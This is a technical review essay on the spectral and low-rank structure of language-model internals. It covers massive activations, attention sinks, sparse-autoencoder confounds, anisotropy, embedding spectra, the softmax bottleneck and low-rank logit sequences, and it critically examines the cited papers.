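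Mingjie Sun and colleagues described these values in 2024 and called them massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are a thousand to a million times the size of a typical activation. They appear mostly at delimiters and at the first token of a text, which in many models is a special start marker. They hardly vary from text to text.

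The same tokens also attract attention. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, even though it carries little information, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add at some position still has to put its weight somewhere. If $W_V$ maps the first token's hidden state to almost zero, attending to that token leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged, so the head has almost no effect at that position. A massive activation helps heads attend to the token reliably. Each block rescales its input to a fixed length, and a vector with a few enormous coordinates is nearly the same in every text after rescaling, which gives the heads a stable key to match.

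Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked six models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, layer by layer on 7,500 school maths problems. They recorded the length of the first token's hidden state, the share of attention heads that gave that token an average weight of at least 0.3, and the entropy of the spectrum. In the layer where the first token's length jumps by a factor of 1,000 or more, the entropy drops sharply and most heads start attending strongly to the first token. Changes in length from one layer to the next had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of heads. Earlier work had noticed the dip in entropy across the middle layers and named it a compression valley.

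### A bound on the top singular value

One very long row is enough to produce the dip. Let $X$ hold the hidden states of one text at one layer, with one row per token and no centring. Write $M = \|x_0\|^2$ for the squared length of the first token's row and $R$ for the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, define

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

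which is 0 if every other row is perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The proof takes one line. The largest squared singular value is the most that the squared projections of all rows onto any one direction can add up to, so projecting every row onto $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$ gives a lower bound:

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \|Xv\|^2 = \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R.$$

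The total squared length is $M + R$, so the top component's share is at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. In practice, $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$ in the middle layers, so the length of the first row alone nearly determines the top singular value. A high share keeps the entropy low, where the entropy is the logarithm of the eigenvalue effective rank, computed without centring.

Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens, the first hidden state has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, and all of them are perpendicular to one another. Then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 1,023 and $\alpha$ is 0. The top direction holds 99.9% of the squared length, the entropy is 0.02 bits, and the effective rank is 1.015. Without the first hidden state, the effective rank is 1,023.

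To show that the massive activation causes the dip, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed it from LLaMA3 8B by setting the output of the first layer's MLP to zero at the first token only. The first token's hidden state stayed within twice the length of the others instead of growing at least a hundred times longer. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and no head used the first token as a sink, whereas at least 85% normally do. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in more than one layer, and the entropy recovered fully only when the researchers intervened at all of those layers. They also mention models in which the entropy recovered but the sinks survived, so massive activations are less closely linked to attention sinks than to the spectrum.

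The units of the reported entropy are unclear. If the value is 0.5 bits, the effective rank is $2^{0.5} \approx 1.4$, so the model would still be almost rank one after the intervention. Other plots in the paper show "normalized entropy", which usually means the entropy divided by its maximum. For a text of 200 tokens, a normalized value of 0.5 would be an effective rank of about 14 and a value of 0.02 would be about 1.1, which fits the word "decompression" better. On either reading, the intervention removes the collapse.

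### Do the middle layers compress information?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that transformers mix information between tokens in the early layers, compress it between roughly 20% and 85% of the model's depth, and refine it at the end. They suggest that in the middle phase a few dominant directions preserve the high-level context and discard redundancies. They support this by noting that linear classifiers trained on hidden states do best at 25–75% of a model's depth, where the entropy is low.

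The bound can't support this, because it holds whatever the other tokens do. In the example above they fill 1,023 dimensions, and the entropy is still 0.02 bits. The intervention in LLaMA3 8B even counts somewhat against compression. Once the first token had an ordinary length, the spectrum no longer collapsed, which it would have done if the remaining tokens had also been confined to a direction or two. (The evidence is imperfect, since removing the sinks changes the other hidden states too.)

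*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives more direct evidence. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 holds 97% of the variance, but when Delisle and Tan left out the first position and ran PCA again, PC1 held only 3%. The variance outside PC1 is spread over many directions, with the next 64 components, out of more than 4,000 dimensions, covering 31% of it. This fits Chun and colleagues' finding that in Llama 3 the participation ratio over a set of sentences rose towards the middle layers.

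Delisle and Tan's classifier results are even harder to reconcile with the compression account. They trained linear classifiers on middle-layer hidden states for four tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy was 86.4% both with and without PC1. With PC1 alone it was 38%, compared with about 35% for guessing. The direction that makes the entropy low therefore contributes almost nothing to the kind of task that compression is supposed to help. Ordinary tokens may still be compressed somewhat in the middle layers, but measuring this would require a spectrum for each layer that excludes the very long hidden states.

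### Which tokens carry the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan studied ten models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma. They recorded the residual stream in the middle layer on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. After centring, PC1 held between about 70% of the variance (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B). A shared mean can't explain this, since centring would have removed it. Leaving out the first position had very different effects from model to model:

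| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with start marker | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, without start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% |

The Qwen row more likely reflects massive activations beyond the first position than ordinary tokens lining up along PC1. The passages average about 79 tokens, so first positions make up roughly 1.3% of the data, close to the 1.4% of GPT-2's hidden states that are extremely long. The figure is 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, so both must also have long hidden states later in the passage, which leaving out position one does not remove. Delisle and Tan also tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, by removing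 every hidden state more than five times the median length. This took out 0.8% of the tokens and, in an early layer, reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%.

The start marker matters for a similar reason. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B still has a dominant direction, but removing the first position does not eliminate it. Without the marker, Gemma-2-2B has hardly any dominant direction. A reported share of variance for either model is hard to interpret unless the researchers state whether they added the marker.

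The range of 70 to 99.9% is less general than it sounds, because PC1's share also depends on passage length. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 88% of the variance with chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. These shares are close to what we would expect if every passage, whatever its length, had the same number of tokens with long vectors. At 88%, PC1 has about 7.1 times the variance of all other components combined. Dividing this ratio by 4 and by 16 for the longer passages predicts shares of 64% and 31%. The spectrum can therefore look much flatter in longer passages even if the model treats ordinary tokens the same way.

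### What the dominant direction does to sparse autoencoders

The usual score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and since squared lengths add for perpendicular parts, the unexplained fractions satisfy

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

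SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, so the term with $U_{\text{PC1}}$ is negligible, and

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.9989 and the factor $1/(1-w_1)$ is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAE for this model leaves only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but it leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The variance outside PC1 must contain almost everything that distinguishes one ordinary token from another. In Gemma-2-9B, the factor is only 3.3.

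The dominant direction also distorts attempts to find the most important entries in an SAE's dictionary. A common method is to set one entry's coefficient to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Delisle and Tan ranked the entries this way, retrained the SAEs from different random starts, and counted an entry as recurring if its cosine with some entry in the other dictionary was at least 0.7. In the five worst-affected models, only 5–11% of the top 50 entries recurred, compared with 47–63% of all entries, although one would expect the important entries to recur most.

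The reason is that one direction has many exact sparse descriptions. Take a hidden state $a v_1$ that lies along PC1, with $a > 0$. A dictionary may contain $v_1$ itself. It may instead contain

$$d_\pm = \tfrac12 v_1 \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v_1$. With a coefficient of $a$ on both, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a v_1$. The main SAEs in this study limit only how many coefficients are nonzero, so both solutions have the same loss. Another training run can end up with a different vector $u'$. If $u'$ is perpendicular to $u$, the entries of the two runs have cosines of ¼ in absolute value and don't match, even though both pairs rebuild the same direction without error.

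The same arithmetic explains why these entries look so important. Removing $d_+$ halves the reconstruction's PC1 component, but it also adds an error of $0.87a$ along $u$, because nothing now cancels the other entry, and $a$ is very large on tokens with a massive activation. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each entry's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four of the affected models. About 1% of entries are of this kind, and on the longest tokens they take up around 63 of the 64 coefficients the SAE may use. In GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the ranking raised the share of recurring top entries from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

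A penalty on the size of the coefficients should help, since the pair $d_\pm$ needs coefficients adding up to $2a$ and $v_1$ needs only $a$. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top entries that recurred across runs from 6% to 95%, while changing sparsity and error by less than 1%. This reasoning also predicts that a single aligned entry would replace the partly aligned ones. Instead, their number grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The two-entry picture therefore explains only part of why the penalty made different runs settle on similar entries.

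Delisle and Tan's main remedy, the PC1 bypass, keeps that direction out of the SAE. They compute $v_1$ from centred hidden states, subtract each hidden state's component along it, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the exact component back to the output. They have to restore the component because the model depends on it. Fixing it at its average in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats per token. With the bypass, 73–99.5% of the top 50 entries recurred in the affected models, up from 4–39.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% everywhere else. For an existing SAE, leaving the PC1-aligned entries out of the ranking did about as well on recurrence.

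The bypass improves the ranking more than it improves the dictionary. Between 44% and 68% of entries recur across training runs with or without it, so most of the disagreement between runs has another cause. On average, the bypass changed the performance of classifiers built on 20 entries by at most one percentage point. Many published SAEs avoid the scoring problem because their developers normalised the activations or left out the special tokens. For the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 dictionaries, the typical error outside PC1 is only 2–5% higher than the total error.

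### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

An older explanation of anisotropy is that the training loss keeps pushing the embeddings of rare tokens in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, reasoned that models without a large vocabulary of rare tokens should then avoid anisotropy. They measured the mean cosine in models that read characters or bytes, and found high values in at least one layer of each. ByT5 and CANINE-c, which predict characters or bytes as well as reading them, seemed even more anisotropic than the rest. In speech models, every layer had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Results for vision transformers were mixed, with one model (MiT) close to isotropic in every layer. Most of the convolutional networks they tested for comparison were also isotropic.

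Godey and colleagues also argue that a common drift, meaning a shift of all hidden states in one direction, doesn't always explain the high cosines. They correlated the mean cosine in each layer with the length of the mean hidden state, and for several models found no significant relation. That test seems weak. For independently drawn pairs, the mean cosine is exactly the squared length of the mean vector after rescaling every hidden state to length one:

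$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(x,y)\big] = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right]\right\|^2.$$

A positive mean cosine therefore always implies a shared direction in this sense. They used the length of the raw mean, which also grows when all hidden states get longer and can be dominated by a few tokens with long hidden states. It may therefore fail to track the mean cosine, even when a shared direction fully explains that cosine.

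Their case that the architecture causes anisotropy relies on a single untrained block, initialised like BERT's. They added a common vector to its inputs and found that the outputs were always slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were. As they lengthened the common vector, attention became sharper, with more weight on fewer tokens. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that hidden states drift because drifting makes sharp attention easier to achieve. They acknowledge that an untrained block cannot show how training proceeds, and that the effect on attention is small when the common vector is short.

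Machina and Mercer argued the opposite in 2024, citing the larger Pythia models as a counterexample. Some of this disagreement may come from measuring different layers. In Delisle and Tan's measurements of Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 59% after layer 2, around 93% from layer 3 to layer 5, and 6% after the final normalisation. The model would therefore look nearly rank one in its middle layers but nearly isotropic at its output.

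The same experiment included untrained copies of the network with three different random initialisations. Their PC1 shares stayed between about 4% and 5% at every layer, so the architecture alone does not produce the dominant direction in this model. This is consistent with Godey and colleagues' result, because centring removes the kind of shared mean that raises the cosine in their untrained block. It may well be that the architecture produces a modest mean cosine and training raises the PC1 share above 90%.

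How training does this is still unclear. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation based on token frequency. Across checkpoints of Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. They picture meanings as lying on a curved surface. If frequent tokens stay very close to their centres, the surface looks nearly flat in the sample, so updates mostly reinforce directions along it. In their experiments, low-rank subspaces fitted to the activations during training did capture more of the gradient than other subspaces of the same rank. However, the frequency pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, with correlations of −0.2 and +0.1 in its two sizes. The match between activations and gradients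 also doesn't show which shaped the other. Their explanation concerns the general spread of representations, so it doesn't explain why one hidden state in a hundred becomes a thousand times longer than the rest.

Specific weights seem to produce the dominant direction in those hidden states. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed Pythia models through training and found that the massive activations, the sinks and the low entropy all appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Delisle and Tan removed the component along the middle layer's PC1 from the output of a single early MLP. This raised the loss from 2.6 to 10.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.6 to 10.1 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Putting the component back at the middle layer did not repair the damage, which suggests that the layers in between depend on it. The same operation had no effect on the loss in GPT-2, so that model must either produce the direction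 in some other way or build it up over several layers.

Massive activations do not seem to arise only because attention heads need an off switch. OpenAI's GPT OSS models have a switch built in, a learned term that lets a head withhold its weight from every token, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations at the first token. They suggest that the model also uses the first token to store a constant bias, which the built-in switch cannot hold. A different architectural change lowered PC1's share of the variance in DINOv2, a vision transformer. The share over image patches is 96% in the original model and 4% in a version trained with four extra blank tokens, called registers. But Delisle and Tan left the registers out of that measurement, so the long vectors may only have moved there.

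## The spectrum of the token embeddings and of the output layer

In Pythia-160M, the dominant direction of the middle layers is mostly absent from the token embedding table. PCA of an embedding table usually finds a shared mean, a few strong components and a long tail of weak ones. It counts each token once, however often the token occurs in text, so the result depends mostly on rare tokens, which make up most of a vocabulary.

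In 2018, Mu and Viswanath described the mean and the strong components of the word vectors of the time. The top components mostly reflected word frequency. Their method, "all-but-the-top", subtracts the mean and removes those components. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), this improved results on downstream tasks, which suggests that the many weaker components held much of the information useful for those tasks.

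### How rare tokens come to share a direction

In 2019 Gao and colleagues described a similar pattern in models that generate text and called it representation degeneration. The training step for the output layer shows how it can arise. Let $w_v$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for token $v$, so that its logit is $h \cdot w_v$ for a final hidden state $h$. If the next token is $y$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w_v$ by

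$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=y] - p_v\big)\,h.$$

The vector of the token that occurred moves towards $h$, and every other token's vector moves away from $h$ in proportion to the probability $p_v$ that the model gave that token. If a token never occurs in the training text, its vector only moves away. If the model also gives that token about the same small probability everywhere, the vector's total movement points opposite to the mean hidden state $\bar h$. The vectors of all such tokens therefore drift in the same direction, more slowly as $p_v$ shrinks.

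This direction is also useful to the model. When $h = \bar h$, the hidden state carries no information about the particular context, so a good model should predict roughly by base rates. That requires $w_v \cdot \bar h \approx \ln f_v + \text{const}$, where $f_v$ is the token's frequency. A token a thousand times rarer than another should get a logit about 6.9 lower, so the output vectors have to spread out along $\bar h$ by log frequency. We should therefore expect successful training to produce roughly this kind of frequency direction, and it needn't be a defect.

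A separate input table behaves differently, because a row receives a gradient only when its token occurs. But many models use a single "tied" matrix for both input and output. Shravan cites a 2026 result by Lopardo and colleagues that tied matrices resemble the output matrices of comparable untied models more than those models' input tables. The frequency direction in a tied input table may therefore be mostly a by-product of the output layer.

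*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports a possible end point of this drift. For each token in an output matrix, Miyashita summed the absolute components of its vector along all the singular directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the average total was 29.2, but a large group of tokens, including Thai words, Arabic diacritics and other rarely used entries, all scored about 3.01. Miyashita suggests that these tokens share one "garbage" direction. Similar scores aren't enough to show this, because the score depends heavily on a vector's length. Independent random vectors drawn at one scale in 1,536 dimensions would also have scores that agree to within about 2%. Measuring the cosines between these tokens would show whether they share a direction.

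### Six current models compared

Shravan measured the mean embedding and the mean cosine between random tokens in six models. If a model's embeddings have similar lengths, the mean cosine is about the squared length of the mean embedding divided by the squared length of a typical embedding, which gives the last column.

| Model | Length of the mean | Mean cosine | Implied typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
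| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

Shravan concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, excluding SmolLM2. This seems to be wrong, because doubling every embedding doubles the length of the mean but leaves every angle unchanged. GPT-OSS has a long mean because its embeddings are long, and the mean accounts for only about 5% of their squared length. By mean cosine, SmolLM2, the smallest model, is the outlier at 45%. The shared mean is modest in the other five models.

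Shravan's further suggestion that tied embeddings help explain the GPT-OSS figure conflicts with Miyashita's measurement of 21.76 for the top singular value of the same model's output matrix. If that matrix were also the input table, its 201,088 rows would have a mean vector of length 21.99, and its top singular value would be at least $\sqrt{201{,}088} \times 21.99 \approx 9{,}860$. The two tables are therefore separate, unless one of the measurements is wrong.

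### Outliers and a bulk in GPT-2

Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, subtracted the mean from GPT-2's table of token embeddings (50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions) and found roughly 10 to 30 singular values clearly larger than the rest, which quickly level off. Seddik describes the table as a low-rank signal plus isotropic noise, which has equal variance in every direction.

With 65 tokens per dimension, the Marchenko–Pastur law confines the eigenvalues of isotropic noise to between 0.77 and 1.26 times its variance, so the outliers, which lie far above the other eigenvalues, can't be a sampling accident. The evidence that the bulk is noise is much weaker. Seddik compared the bulk with the Silverstein law, a generalisation of Marchenko–Pastur that allows unequal variances, and took the variances from the same embedding table. With so many tokens per dimension, the predicted spectrum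 is almost the same as the input variances, only slightly smoothed, so nearly any table would pass this test, including one whose bulk carried a lot of meaning.

### From word frequencies to spectral decay

A derivation in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a noise-like bulk might contain. It concerns the embeddings that a model meets in running text, where "the" counts thousands of times and a rare name once. Suppose the $k$-th most common token has frequency $p_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, and every token has an embedding $v_k$ of length one. Without centring, the covariance is

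$$\Sigma = \sum_k p_k\, v_k v_k^\top.$$

If the embeddings were exactly orthogonal, each $v_k$ would be an eigenvector with eigenvalue $p_k$. For example, three tokens with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give the eigenvalues 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Huang and colleagues assume the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of order $1/\sqrt d$, and conclude that the eigenvalues still follow $k^{-\alpha}$ and the singular values of the data $k^{-\alpha/2}$.

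This decay comes entirely from how often each token is used. If we count each of the three tokens once, as in PCA of the embedding table itself, all three eigenvalues are 1/3. So a power law in the embeddings of running text doesn't show that the table has low rank, and it can't explain the spectrum that Seddik measured.

The power law also has to stop, because 50,257 vectors can't all be orthogonal in 768 dimensions. Under Zipf's classic law, where the frequency of the $k$th most common token is proportional to $1/k$, tokens beyond the 768th make up about 37% of the text. This case is just outside the range the proof covers. If the embeddings of those tokens spread evenly over all directions, they add about 0.0005 to every eigenvalue, as much as the 184th most common token adds along its own direction. The power law would then give way to a plateau around the 180th component. Huang and colleagues'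 final spectrum has this shape, a power law followed by a flat tail.

### Is the bulk noise?

In this model the plateau consists of the embeddings of tens of thousands of rare tokens. The model can look up each embedding exactly, but together they have the spectrum of white noise. That may be why Huang and colleagues treat the tail as white noise in their proof but describe it as fine-grained meaning in their introduction. Both descriptions can be true, because a flat spectrum shows only that the variance is equal in every direction.

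Some evidence suggests that the detail is real. Shravan subtracted the mean from each of the six tables and looked up the nearest neighbours of selected words. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all "run" with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. For the two word families without artefacts from how the tokenizer splits words, such variants made up about two-thirds of the top five neighbours, averaged over the models, compared with essentially none in a table of random vectors. Related words such as "running" were missing from the nearest neighbours of "run", so the tables seem to record which word a token spells more strongly than how words derive from one another.

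But these neighbours could depend on the top components as well as on the bulk. Huang and colleagues offer more direct evidence from training GPT-2 with simulated 4-bit numbers, whose rounding errors should damage small singular values proportionally the most. By step 100 the stable rank of the representations had fallen to 1.00, against 1.08 with 16-bit numbers. However, the rounding affected all the weights, activations and gradients, so it's hard to attribute the effect to the small singular values in particular. A cleaner test would project the bulk out of a trained table and measure how much the loss rises. Until someone does this for GPT-2, the bulk seems more likely to be stored detail about tokens than noise, mainly because the model has to tell its 50,257 tokens apart.

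GPT-2's learned position embeddings form a low-rank table. It has one vector for each of 1,024 positions, and these vectors use under 10% of the 768 dimensions. Ning and colleagues' PCA plots show them as a helix. Random vectors would need more than half the dimensions to reach 95% of the variance, so the low count isn't a sampling effect. Positions have a natural order, and if the vectors change smoothly along it, the principal components look like sine waves. A vocabulary has no such order, and the token embedding table needs many more dimensions.

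### What the width of the output layer rules out

The architecture imposes a low rank at the output. A table of logits is the product of hidden states and $W_U$, so its rank is at most $d$, however many contexts and tokens it covers. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. Yang and colleagues formalised this limit in 2017 as the softmax bottleneck. GPT-2 computes 768 numbers per context, and these determine all 50,257 logits.

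The bottleneck rules out any set of predictions whose table of log-probabilities has a rank above $d+1$. If language needs a higher rank, the model can only approximate it. Even with $d = 2$, though, a model can make any token its top prediction. If the output vectors are different points on the unit circle, a hidden state that points in the same direction as a token's vector gives that token the largest logit. Making the hidden state longer brings the token's probability as close to 1 as desired.

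Such a model fails when two dissimilar tokens are both likely. Suppose their vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. A hidden state that scores them equally has the form $(0,c)$ and gives both a logit of zero. A token at $(0,1)$ then scores higher if $c$ is positive, and a token at $(0,-1)$ scores higher if $c$ is negative. Chang and McCallum argued in 2022 that real language models have a version of this problem.

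Carlini and colleagues used the rank limit in 2024 to recover the width of commercial models from their outputs. There is also evidence that the limit harms small models. Some small models get worse late in training and then level off. Godey and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this happens because the models' hidden states are too narrow for the rank of the distributions they have to predict. They found degenerate representations late in training mostly in models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions. But a narrow model has less capacity throughout, so it is difficult to attribute the decline to the output layer alone.

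None of this limits how many features the hidden states represent. Almost any large collection of hidden states would give a logit table of rank $d$, whether they represent few features or many.

### Logits over sequences of tokens

The softmax bottleneck concerns one next token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found low rank of a different kind in longer continuations. Their matrix has one row for each history $h$, which is the beginning of a text. Its columns are pairs $(f, z)$ of a future $f$, which is a possible continuation, and a next token $z$. The entry is

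$$L[z \mid h \circ f],$$

the logit of $z$ after the model has read $h$ followed by $f$, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the columns cover all futures up to some length, a single row contains everything needed to generate text of that length from $h$.

The complete matrix is too big to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from different Wikipedia passages. They kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each future, which gives about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns. They tested five trained models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

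No single rank is reported, because the singular values have no cutoff. Apart from the largest, they fall roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.536$ for OLMo-7b and slightly above ½ in most other cases. When $\alpha$ is above ½, the sum of the squared singular values converges, so for any given relative error a fixed rank is enough, even if the matrix keeps growing. At ½ the squares fall as $1/i$, whose sum has no limit, and below ½ the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix to keep the same relative error.

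A fixed rank may still be enormous. If the power law held exactly for an infinite matrix with $\alpha = 0.536$, capturing half of the sum of squared singular values would take about 8,600 components, and capturing 90% would take about 40 trillion. Counting the largest singular value, which the fit leaves out, would lower these figures. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponent tends to drop slightly as they add histories and futures. Because the measured value is so close to ½, the extrapolation to all possible texts is not very secure.

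The approximation does better when judged by its predictions. Golowich and colleagues converted the approximated logits to probabilities and measured their average KL divergence from the model's own probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two agree. As the rank rose from 5 to 500, it fell along a power law, and the curve looked much the same for matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries. So a few hundred directions capture much of how these models respond to histories, and adding more texts doesn't seem to change the pattern.

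### Why the width does not force this

The low rank of the sequence matrix does not follow from the softmax bottleneck. Golowich and colleagues show this with a hypothetical model of width 1. Its logits after any text $s$ are a single number $c(s)$ times a fixed vector, so its next-token table has rank 1. In the sequence matrix, the number for history $h$ and future $f$ is $c(h \circ f)$, and these numbers need not follow any pattern. If $c$ is 1 when the future repeats the history exactly and 0 otherwise, the numbers form an identity matrix, whose rank equals the number of histories. In the measured matrices, each future contributes only 50 columns, fewer than the width of any of these models, so the width does not limit the rank of even one future's columns.

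Training appears to create the low-rank structure. Before training, the exponent in OLMo-1b was only 0.374. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly. The linear relationships between histories held when Golowich and colleagues replaced the futures with randomly shuffled tokens, and those in one trained model overlapped strongly with those in another.

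They used these relationships to generate text, writing the row for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other histories. To continue the prompt, they ran the model on each of those histories followed by the text generated so far, and sampled the next token from the weighted sum of the logits. Over 15 tokens, this method stayed closer to OLMo-1b's real predictions than OLMo-1b itself did when given only the last five tokens. Weights fitted only to next-token logits worked well for the first token but much worse afterwards, which confirms that the sequence matrix has structure that the single-token table lacks. Because the method uses 40,000 weights, however, the experiment is better evidence of linear relationships than of low rank.

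Golowich and colleagues also prove that the rank is exactly $d$ if and only if a simple recurrent model with a state of $d$ numbers can produce the same distribution. That model multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current token and position, and computes the logits as a linear function of the state. Low rank is therefore a property of the network's behaviour. A linear state of that size would be enough to produce the outputs, but the real network may compute them with quite different internal features.

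### Reading the singular vectors of the output matrix

Unlike most spectra, the spectrum of the output matrix has singular vectors that can be labeled with tokens, because each row of $W_U^\top$ corresponds to a token. Miyashita took the SVD of this matrix in three models and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores on each of the top 30 singular vectors. Many of the lists are easy to interpret. In GPT-OSS-120B, the list for the first vector contains punctuation and words such as "the" and "and", and later lists contain software terms or numbers. Gemma-2-2B has one list of French plural adjectives and another of adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably". Its most coherent lists contain English words spelled with the long s of books printed before the nineteenth century. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most coherent lists contain Korean characters.

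Miyashita scored each list by the mean cosine between its tokens' output vectors. Miyashita doesn't report the first direction's share of the total squared length, but the token scores give an upper limit on it, because the absolute values of a vector's $d$ components add up to at most $\sqrt d$ times its length.

| Model | Top two singular values | First direction's share, at most | Mean cosine within lists: average, highest |
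|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.8, 11.4 | 6% | 0.14, 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.7, 107.2 | 43% | 0.39, 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.4, 22.9 | 21% | 0.25, 0.64 |

Miyashita did not centre the matrices, so the large first singular values in Gemma and Qwen may partly reflect a shared mean. The mean is especially misleading in an output matrix, because adding the same vector to every token's output vector shifts all the logits equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. The largest singular value could therefore belong to a direction that barely affects the predictions.

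A shared mean also raises the cosines. If it accounted for all of the first direction, randomly chosen tokens would have mean cosines of about 0.4 in Gemma and 0.2 in Qwen, close to the averages for the lists. Only the higher cosines are clearly evidence of structure, and selection raises even these somewhat, since tokens that score high on the same vector must share a component. Miyashita gives no figures for random tokens.

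The readable lists also cover only a small part of each matrix. Thirty vectors are 1–2% of the directions, and twenty tokens are about one in ten thousand of the vocabulary. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so each direction has an equally valid list at its other end, which Miyashita's code does not print. Some of the printed lists are mixtures. One in GPT-OSS combines "auditor" with "evangel", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot", which Miyashita reads as a shared idea of authority and its subversion. A simpler explanation is that singular vectors have to be orthogonal, and a direction chosen under that constraint can easily combine several unrelated groups of tokens.

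Miyashita describes the singular directions as the fundamental axes of the model's choice of words. The SVD shows which tokens would score higher if a hidden state moved along one of these directions. It can't show whether hidden states ever move along the long-s direction by itself or only along combinations of many directions, because Miyashita's method doesn't use activations.

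## Low rank and sparsity in the weight matrices

People often call the weight matrices inside the layers low rank. This can mean that the architecture caps the rank, as it does for an attention head's product $W_VW_O$; that the singular values of a trained matrix fall quickly; that deleting the small singular values leaves the model's predictions intact; or that the change fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) makes to the matrix is low rank.

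The architecture limits the rank of each attention head separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of width 128 in each layer, so each head can write to at most 128 dimensions, but together they can write to all 4,096.

The other three claims are independent of one another, as some matrices with 1,000 rows and columns show:

- One singular value is 100 and the other 999 are 1. The top direction holds 91% of the sum of squares. But if the inputs have no component along it, keeping only that direction makes every output zero.
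- The identity matrix has a completely flat spectrum. If all its inputs lie in the same ten dimensions, a matrix of rank 10 can replace it without changing any output.
- Fine-tuning adds a matrix of rank one to the identity. The change has low rank, but the spectrum is still almost flat, and truncation does damage if the inputs fill all 1,000 dimensions.
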